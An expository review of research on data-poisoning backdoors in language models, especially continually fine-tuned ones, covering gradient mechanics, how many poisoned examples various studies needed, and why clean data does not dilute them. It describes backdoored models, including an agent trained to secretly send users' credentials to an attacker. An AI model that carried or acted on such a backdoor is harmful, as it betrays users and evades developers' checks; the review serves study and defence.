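# Small-scale data poisoning of continually fine-tuned language models

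## Backdoors, fine-tuning and models that keep learning after release

Data poisoning means deliberately putting harmful examples in a model's training data. It can make a language model behave normally in almost every conversation and misbehave only when a particular cue appears. A few hundred examples have been enough in several experiments, and the number needed hardly grows with the amount of clean data. The problem is most serious for models that developers keep training after release on data from users and software agents, because some of that data comes from strangers.

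A chatbot might answer English questions in English but switch to German whenever a question mentions one fictional person, Elena Marsh. This quirk is harmless and easy to check, and the chatbot's other answers give no hint of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a switch from English to German in some experiments for much the same reason. Anyone can score a change of language objectively, and the score does not depend on how capable the model is.

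### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers learned during training. Pretraining on a huge body of text gives the weights their first useful values. Fine-tuning then adjusts those values using a smaller and more selective dataset.

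At each step of the adjustment, the training program draws a batch of examples, each consisting of a prompt x and a desired response y. For each example it computes a loss, which is the negative log-probability that the current model assigns to y, summed over the tokens of y.

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together. The program then works out the gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, averages it over the batch, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

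θ_new = θ − η · (average of ∇ℓ over the batch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, though common optimisers also rescale it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned with batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.00005 and a single pass through the data. With 100,000 examples, that makes 3,125 steps.

The formula has no term for where an example came from. A bad example in a batch of 32 supplies one of the 32 gradients in the average. It often accounts for more than 1/32 of the change to the weights, because a response to which the model assigns very low probability, such as a German answer to an English question, usually produces a larger gradient than one the model was already likely to give.

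In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset contains the desired responses in full. Developers now usually add further stages. The models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public, went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Each example for preference tuning contains a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The older method, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), trains a separate reward model on human rankings and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model. *OLMo-Detect*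 (2026) describes a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check on the answer to a sum.

In supervised data, a poisoned example for the Marsh chatbot is a question about Marsh with a German answer. In preference data, it is a pair in which the German answer is labeled "chosen". Preference sets can be large. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the one for Olmo 3 contained two sets of 125,000 pairs and another 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The same study found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after preference training and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. No attacker was involved, so a model can evidently learn behavior from preference pairs that nobody intended to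 teach it.

Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weight matrices and trained a small correction, called an adapter, alongside them:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, with r at 4, the trained part took up 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. If an adapter this small can improve mathematical reasoning, it can very probably hold a backdoor, such as a rule about one name. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA gives back W₀, so a developer who has kept the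 adapter can undo everything the model learned through it, including the useful parts.

### Weights and external memory

Many products that seem to learn from their users never change the model's weights. They save notes or past conversations in a database and add the relevant ones to later prompts. If the database contains an instruction to answer questions about Marsh in German, whoever maintains it can find, read and delete that instruction, which stops the behaviour.

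Fine-tuning spreads a change across many weights that also do other work, rather than storing it in a separate note, and the change reaches everyone who uses the updated model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It covers attacks that involve parameter updates and leaves out those that work only through prompts, examples in the context or retrieved content. Attackers can also poison a memory store, and could do wide damage if many users share it, but the remedies are different. If a developer trains on conversations that a stored note has shaped, the note can affect the weights too, and deleting it afterwards would not undo that effect.

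### What counts as a backdoor, and how to measure one

A poisoned example is a training example that links a cue, called the trigger, to a behaviour the developer does not want. In the running example, the trigger is Marsh's name. Li and colleagues list other kinds of trigger, including long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages, and conclude that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string. A trigger can also be a topic or a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation.

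A conditional behaviour is anything a model does only when some condition holds. Answering in German when the user writes in German is a welcome example. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour that someone has implanted through training and tied to a trigger. A model could also pick up the Marsh habit by accident, if most of the training conversations about Marsh happened to come from German readers. The accident and the implant may look exactly alike from the outside, so a developer who finds such a behaviour may struggle to tell whether there was an attack.

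The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes backdoors from untargeted poisoning, which damages a model's general performance, and from targeted poisoning, which aims to cause errors on specific inputs. Li and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from alignment drift, a shift in the model's safety behaviour that needs no trigger, such as refusing too little or too much. In their tests, entirely benign fine-tuning examples could weaken a model's safety training. Ordinary evaluations have a fair chance of detecting such drift, whereas backdoors are designed to evade them.

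Three rates describe a backdoor. The results in this table are invented, for the Marsh chatbot and 200 test questions of each kind.

| Measure | Test questions | What counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Mention Elena Marsh | Answers in German | 190 of 200, or 95% |
| Clean accuracy | Mention no such name | Answers in English | 199 of 200, or 99.5% |
| Near-trigger accuracy | Mention Helena Marsh or Elena Marshall | Answers in English | 150 of 200, or 75% |

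The third rate measures how precise the learned condition is. At 75%, the chatbot has learned a looser condition than the attacker intended, perhaps "names rather like this one", and an innocent user might trigger it by accident. Souly and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they added poisoned batches to the pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion weights. Clean accuracy held steady, but near-trigger accuracy fell, and further training on clean text soon restored it. Work on image classifiers often uses "clean accuracy" to mean test accuracy on unaltered images, so its figures do not always measure the same thing as those for language models.

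An attacker wants all three rates high. A developer who does not know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which a successful backdoor does not change.

### The attacker's position

The usual threat model assumes an attacker who can add only a small number of examples to the training data, and who wants the model to misbehave reliably when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) assume the attacker can place 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and has no access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues call control over some of the training data the most common assumption in the literature. They also describe attackers with stronger or different capabilities, such as direct access to the weights or the ability to publish a tampered adapter for others to download.

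OpenAI described InstructGPT's training data in detail, which helps in judging how realistic the modest version is. Most of the prompts came from customers who used a web interface and had been notified that their data could go into training. OpenAI capped the number at 200 per user, which is more than the 100 examples with which Wan and colleagues got results. But those customers supplied only the prompts. Hired labellers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, so a customer who asked about Marsh had no direct way to attach a German answer. A dishonest labeller would have been better placed to do so. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about outside contractors, and they concede that how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data is less well studied than how practical it is to plant text on the public web.

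OpenAI also split its data by user, so nobody appeared in both the training and validation sets. This is good practice because it stops a model from scoring well by memorising individual customers. It also means that a cue in the training data that only one customer ever submits will be missing from the validation data.

### From stop signs to instruction data

The first backdoors in neural networks were in image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts it if it scores well on a private test set. They trained detectors of US traffic signs on images that included stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detectors classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker,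 compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. A yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office also worked. When they retrained a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, so the backdoor had partly survived. The retraining had left the network's early layers unchanged, which must have helped the backdoor survive.

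Gu and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training, and in their experiments on handwritten digits the attack still worked when a tenth of the training images carried the trigger. Later the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested a weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 (less than 0.01%) gave an attack success rate above 90% on a face-recognition system.

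Wan and colleagues applied the idea to language models that follow instructions. They fine-tuned models of between 770 million and 11 billion weights on ten datasets of sentiment and toxicity judgements, and put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of those datasets to make the models judge any text that mentioned a certain name to be positive. They then tested the models on thirteen tasks that had not appeared in training. The models with 3 and 11 billion weights misjudged, on average, close to 100% of negative texts that contained the name, while their ordinary test accuracy did not fall. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-weight model misjudged such texts more than twice as often as the smallest model.

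To motivate their method, Wan and colleagues look at a far simpler model, one that adds up a weight for every phrase in a text and turns the total s into a probability that the text is positive. On an example labelled positive, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's own weight is

−c / (1 + eˢ)

where c is the number of times the trigger occurs. In a text without the trigger c is zero, and so is the gradient. Clean text can go by in any quantity and this one weight will not move. Real networks are less tidy, since the same weights serve many phrases and clean data can disturb what a poisoned example has taught. Still, the toy model gives a first reason to doubt that a large clean dataset simply drowns a small poisoned one.

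Each of the ten datasets supplied about 500 training examples, so the 100 poisoned examples made up roughly 2% of the total. The models went through the data ten times. We cannot tell from this experiment alone whether the number of poisoned examples mattered or their share of the data.

For years most researchers assumed that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that work on poisoning typically gave the attacker a fixed proportion of the data. Chen and colleagues objected to this practice, citing 20% as an example. Pretraining studies lowered the figure, to 0.1% in a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but still expressed it as a percentage. Souly and colleagues argue that percentages are misleading because larger models train on more data, so the same percentage means more poisoned text. For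 the largest model they trained, on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Poisoning that many documents looks hopeless for anyone without great resources, but an attack looks much easier if, as they found, the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow.

### Training that does not stop

All these experiments train a model once and then test it. A continual fine-tuning stream is the sequence of training batches, drawn from newly arriving data, that a developer uses to repeatedly update a released model. Both learning from a stream and poisoning one predate language models. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on Autograph, a network-security program that kept updating its own list of attack signatures. An adversary could make it learn signatures that matched harmless traffic. InstructGPT's developers could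 already repeat their training process by collecting new comparisons on the current best model, training a new reward model on them, and then training the next model.

An attacker can repeatedly poison a model that keeps training on new data. Suppose a developer updates the chatbot every week on 10,000 new conversations, ten of which are questions about Marsh with German answers. These are 0.1% of each update, and they add up to 200 poisoned examples after twenty weeks. Each week's model would differ very little from the one before, so a developer who compared each version only with the previous one might see nothing worth investigating.

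Developers therefore need a fixed reference to compare later versions of the model against. A vetted checkpoint, which is a saved version that has passed a safety evaluation, serves this purpose. Saving versions is routine. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, released intermediate checkpoints from their training runs and used evaluations to decide which to carry forward. When a model is trained on a continuing stream of data, developers can also revert to the vetted checkpoint. Reverting removes everything the model has learned since then, including what was useful, so a developer will want good evidence before doing it.

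A vetted model has only passed the tests it was given. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer also vetted the network and accepted it with the backdoor inside. If the Marsh examples were in the data before the developer saved the checkpoint, the checkpoint will also answer in German, so comparing a later model with it will not reveal the problem.

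## How many poisoned examples are needed

A backdoor might require poisoning either a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. Which of these is true determines whether the ten bad conversations in each weekly update of the Marsh chatbot are worth worrying about.

### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 documents

In the main experiment on this question, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The largest model therefore trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned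 documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The team tested a very simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for fluent text and very high for random text.

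The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model trained on.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
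| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned examples falls by a factor of 22 from the top of the table to the bottom, but the attack works in every row. This is hard to explain if the share determines whether the attack succeeds.

The three counts alone give only a rough idea of how constant the required number is. The threshold for gibberish lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could double between the smallest model and the largest without changing any of the final results. But Souly and colleagues also tracked the attack's success during training. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after reading roughly the same number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500, which makes a doubling less likely.

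A second group of experiments tested the switch from English to German on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and public intermediate checkpoints. The team resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with very different shares had similar success rates after the same number of poisoned examples. The team also started from three checkpoints, the last of which had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first, and trained each one only on poisoned batches. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so the earlier clean text had given no protection.

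Four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The team found in a separate comparison that packing poisoned examples so densely wastes some of them. Even so, any constant number of poisoned examples applies to a particular behaviour and training method, not to language models in general.

### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning is closer to what happens to a chatbot that keeps learning after release. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, ran each combination five times and reported the median. The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples, following almost the same curve regardless of the amount of clean data. One model, trained on 1,000 examples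 including 100 poisoned ones, had an attack success rate of 96%, clean accuracy of 100% and near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

The clearest numbers come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through the company's public interface. They used the German switch again, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The largest dataset therefore needed at most 90, or 0.09% of its pairs. It would have needed 5,000 if the attack required a fixed share of the data and 50 in 1,000 were just enough. Training on 100,000 pairs was expensive, so most of the results at that size come from a single run.

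The learning rate made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. An increase makes sense, since each training step changes the model less at a lower learning rate, but the threshold rose only 4.5-fold for a sixteenfold cut. Llama showed the same tendency.

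GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so Souly and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the learning rate, the model's size or something else.

### The fitted curve

Souly and colleagues then looked for equations linking the success rate s to the number of poisoned examples N and the size of the dataset n. They used symbolic regression, a search through combinations of arithmetic operations, powers and logarithms for a simple formula that fits the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the German switch, the search produced:

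s = (2/n)^(0.9^N)

With no poison, N is zero, the exponent is 1 and s is 2/n, which is practically nothing. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9. The exponent therefore shrinks towards zero, and s climbs towards 1. Taking logarithms twice gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen success rate:

0.9^N = ln(1/s) / ln(n/2)

N = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ] / ln(1/0.9)

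N grows very slowly with the dataset size n, roughly as log log n. For a success rate of 80%, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five to N. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10 million would add fewer than nine.

The exact formula is less reliable than it looks. Taken literally, it puts the 80% mark at 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well short of the 50 to 90 that the team observed. Rounding may explain the gap, since a base of 0.95 instead of 0.9 would give 65 and 76. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other functions would fit about as well, and that the result depends on which operations the search is allowed to use. The fit for Llama had a similar form, but the one for Pythia did not depend on dataset size at all. Dataset size seems to have mattered very little between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The figure for 10 million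 is an extrapolation that the team did not test.

### Does model size matter?

In a summary for an Oxford research group's website, Souly and colleagues wrote that 250 documents could produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, used nearly the same words but limited the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The experiments support only the narrower claim, and they support it more strongly for data volume than for model size.

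In the pretraining runs, model size and data mostly grew together. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, while extra clean text might weaken the poison. These two effects could cancel out, making the number of poisoned examples needed look constant when it isn't. The runs with half and double the usual text are evidence against this for the two smaller models, because a fourfold difference in clean data had little effect. The team did no such runs for the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In the fine-tuning experiments, the team varied the dataset size a hundredfold but never compared a series of models that differed only in size.

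In an earlier study of model size, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were poisoned, and the models went through it five times. Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for two of the three datasets. One taught compliance with harmful requests and the other a political slant, both without a trigger.

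The third dataset did contain a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. The trend was in the same direction but was not significant after five passes (p = 0.13). It becomes significant without Google's Gemma 2, a family in which larger versions were less susceptible than smaller ones to the other two datasets, but excluding the one family with the opposite trend after seeing the results is not very convincing. Most of the OpenAI models Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn the backdoor at all, even after training on 100 poisoned examples five times each.

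Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together. Their results therefore show only the effect of model size, because the effects of number and share can't be separated. If larger models do learn faster from poisoned examples, the number needed should fall as models grow, which would be worse for developers than a constant number.

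In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) varied both model size and dataset size on a smaller scale, fine-tuning Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. At around 50 poisoned examples, both models began to reply to nearly every triggered request with that word, and they went on to give a harmful answer in 60% to 80% of cases. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The threshold hardly changed with the size of the dataset or the model.

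GPT-3.5-turbo also learned the word of agreement from about 50 examples, but it gave almost no harmful answers. Whether 50 examples were enough for this model depends on whether one counts the word of agreement or the harmful answers.

### What the clean data contained

In their experiments on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger. Tan and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. When either team enlarged the dataset, they added harmless instructions, so the ratio of triggered to untriggered harmful requests stayed at one to one. A real developer might have thousands of refusals for each poisoned example, and we can't tell from these runs what would happen then.

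The German experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo fill part of this gap. Their clean data paired English questions with English answers, drawn from the same pool as the poisoned examples. Each clean pair therefore showed the model how to respond when the trigger was missing, yet a hundredfold increase in these pairs made little difference. But the result may not carry over to harmful requests, because safety training does not teach models to avoid answering in German.

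Tan and colleagues also removed every harmful request from the training data, including the refusals, and attached the trigger to harmless prompts instead. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples, rather than 50, to learn the word of agreement reliably. The smaller Llama gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered harmful requests. The kind of data can evidently matter even when the amount does not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean examples of the same task and format strengthened the poison's effect.

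### Preference data, where share may matter

The main evidence that the share of poisoned examples matters comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters by altering part of a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

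Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. When the trigger was present, it preferred the safer response only 42.5% of the time, down from about 73%. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not fall. Attacks on supervised fine-tuning worked with similar numbers of poisoned examples.

The chat model was much harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning against the poisoned reward model, it stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,100, were poisoned. This threshold was about the same for both model sizes.

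The difference probably comes from who writes the responses. In supervised fine-tuning the attacker supplies the text, and every poisoned example directly trains the model to produce it. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and the reward model can reinforce a harmful one only after the chat model has produced it. A model that already refuses most harmful requests will rarely produce one, so a few poisoned prompts give it few chances to learn. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which is that human annotators disagree so often that the method has to tolerate wrong labels anyway.

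Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees in training. They compared two passes through data with 3% poison to one pass through data with 5%. The model saw about 2,550 poisoned prompts in the two passes and only about 2,130 in the single pass, yet the single pass produced the stronger backdoor. This is suggestive, but the two passes used the same 1,276 prompts twice, and the model probably learns less from a repeated prompt than from a new one. Rando and Tramèr also kept the dataset the same size, so 5% always meant the same number of comparisons. A more direct test would have kept the 2,130 poisoned comparisons and doubled the clean ones.

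Their backdoor also had to produce harmful answers to any request, which is more ambitious than a change of language. When they limited the poison to a single topic, 3% was enough for that topic.

### Longer and more complicated behaviours

Souly and colleagues left open whether complicated behaviours need more data, and several studies from 2026 suggest that they often do. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning particular tasks, as few as ten examples could work when the target was simple, but success fell steadily as the target output grew longer. The amount of poison in each example can also vary. A single *PoisonForge* example could mention the target five times, so ten examples might contain fifty mentions.

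*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that success rates varied widely between scenarios. In some, 100 poisoned examples (1% of the data) gave a success rate of at least 99%, while in others the rate stayed below 8% even when 2% of the data was poisoned. One possible reason for the low rates is that the poisoned examples covered too narrow a range of the trigger topic for the model to recognise it in new texts. For models that reason step by step before answering, *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found that success rose with the share of poisoned data, to over 80% at 2%, and was higher in larger models. If the dataset stays the same size, the number of poisoned examples rises along with their share, so this result is equally consistent with success depending on the number.

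*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data for a more complicated behaviour. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, to work as a software agent. When the system prompt gave a certain year, the agent was supposed to do the user's task and also send the user's credentials to an attacker, without mentioning it. The team varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

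In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it usually worked. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the number needed was roughly ten times that for GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German. The backdoor's extra complexity is a likely cause, though the model and training method also differed. Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the clean data only fourfold, from 795 examples to 3,181, so their experiments are a weaker test of very small shares.

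Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with the same data and different seeds had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told the runs apart by watching the loss.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how often models misbehaved without the trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed the malicious behaviour on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did outnumber the clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Models in the second group had often learned to steal credentials but not when to do it. Poisoned examples would rarely be the majority in a large stream of user data, so an attacker there would not have to worry about this problem.

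Poisoning looks less promising for the attacker when it happens during pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch. They then turned them into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned pretraining documents, it never appeared in the finished agents at any of the three sizes. With 2,500, it appeared on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even though the team gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the prompt if the backdoor appeared in any of them.

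Poisoning 0.1% of the text, roughly 500,000 documents, worked far better. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and on 50.9% of individual attempts. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, although all three had trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. This supports the idea that larger models are easier to poison, at least up to 4 billion weights. The design of the documents also made a large difference. Another design with the same trigger and share of poison reached only 3.2% in the largest model.

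These experiments don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data was responsible. Hu and colleagues also put 50,000 poisoned documents into each of three training sets of different sizes. The poison's share fell from 0.07% for the smallest model to 0.025% for the middle one and 0.01% for the largest, while the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Neither the number nor the share explains these results. Each figure comes from one run, and three runs of the middle model in the main experiment ranged from 24% to 84%, so chance could account for much of the variation.

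They also don't contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough to install a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured that backdoor right after pretraining, before later stages could weaken it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the 250-document result makes attacks on training data more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. The newer pretraining experiments used models smaller than the 13-billion-weight one, so they leave that question open.

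The supervised fine-tuning results are the relevant ones for the Marsh chatbot. At ten poisoned conversations a week, the developer's data would contain 50 after five weeks and 90 after nine, which was enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. An agent like the one in *SilentCall* would take 75 weeks to reach the lowest number that worked. These estimates treat the weekly updates as one continuous training run with one learning rate. A real developer might change the learning rate between updates, and the model might forget some of the poison in the meantime.

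## Why clean data does not reliably dilute the poison

GPT-3.5-turbo needed almost as few German answers to learn the language switch from 100,000 examples as from 1,000. Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a developer makes one pass through the data in batches of B examples, with a constant learning rate. Every example contributes 1/B of one update, so over the whole pass the weights move by

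θ_end − θ_start = −(η/B) · (sum of ∇ℓ over poisoned examples + sum of ∇ℓ over clean examples)

The first sum does not depend on the size of the dataset. Extra English conversations make the training run longer, but the German answers about Marsh still update the weights as many times as before. Clean data weakens the backdoor only if its updates move the weights in the opposite direction. Researchers have proposed several reasons why they often don't, but most are still hypotheses.

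### The directions of the gradients

When the model takes a small step on a clean example, its loss on a poisoned example changes by roughly

Δℓ_poison ≈ −η · |∇ℓ_poison| · |∇ℓ_clean| · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. At 90° the cosine is zero and the clean step leaves the backdoor alone. One common explanation is that poisoned examples all push the weights in much the same direction, because they all teach the same link, while clean examples on unrelated subjects push in nearly perpendicular directions.

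Even when clean examples push at nearly a right angle to the poison's direction, they can overwhelm the backdoor if enough of them share a slight opposition to it. Suppose each clean example pushes along the poison's direction with 1% of the strength of a poisoned example. If 100,000 of these pushes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and what remains is worth about three poisoned examples. If they all oppose the backdoor, they are worth 1,000 poisoned examples and would easily overwhelm 50.

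The idea was worked out for image classifiers in 2024 by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. Their networks learned a backdoor within about ten passes through the data, well before they had mastered the ordinary task, so the team treated training as two tasks in sequence. If θ_b stands for the weights after the backdoor task and θ_c for the weights after the clean task, the output for an image x with the trigger is approximately

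f(x; θ_c) ≈ f(x; θ_b) + ∇f(x; θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

If clean training moves the weights at right angles to ∇f, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives unchanged. The argument assumes this right angle. In one of the team's experiments, the angle was about 72° early in training and 79° later, and Zhang and colleagues count anything around 70° as perpendicular. That is a loose standard, because the cosine of 70° is 0.34, whereas two random directions in a network with millions of weights would almost always be within a degree of 90°.

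There is less evidence for language models. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured a cosine of 0.20 (an angle of about 78°) between the gradients of an ordinary backdoor and those of a clean sentiment task. Fine-tuning on the clean task then cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. They attributed the drop to conflict between the two tasks, but by the formula above, a positive cosine should have slightly strengthened the backdoor. They measured the gradients only at the model's last layer, which may explain the discrepancy.

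*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) offers some support from CLIP models, which match images with text. It found that their weights could be split into a clean component and a triggered one. However, *GradSentry* (2026) reports that in language-model fine-tuning, the gradient of a poisoned example spreads over more directions than that of a clean one. This complicates the idea of a single shared push on the weights but doesn't refute it, because *GradSentry* looks at the spread within one example's gradient, and many examples could still share the same spread-out pattern.

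*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example, if strong enough, can implant a backdoor with limited effect on the clean task. In a linear model, clean data hardly constrains the weight for a direction in which clean inputs barely vary, so one extreme example can set that weight. An attacker can't scale up a sentence in the same way, so the result doesn't carry over directly to text.

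Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned. For a linear classifier, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. For a neuron that can also learn a new feature for detecting the trigger, it scales as π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong. The effect on clean accuracy is only of order π². Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant numbers of poisoned examples found in language models. But their theory assumes unlimited data and measures poison as a share, not as a number of examples. If the dataset grows around the same 250 documents, π falls and the trigger must still become stronger, though slowly.

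### The number of steps

Souly and colleagues hypothesize another mechanism, in which a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data for the attack to succeed. This would explain why, in their experiments on Pythia with poisoned batches containing 10%, 25% or 50% poison, the denser batches needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate.

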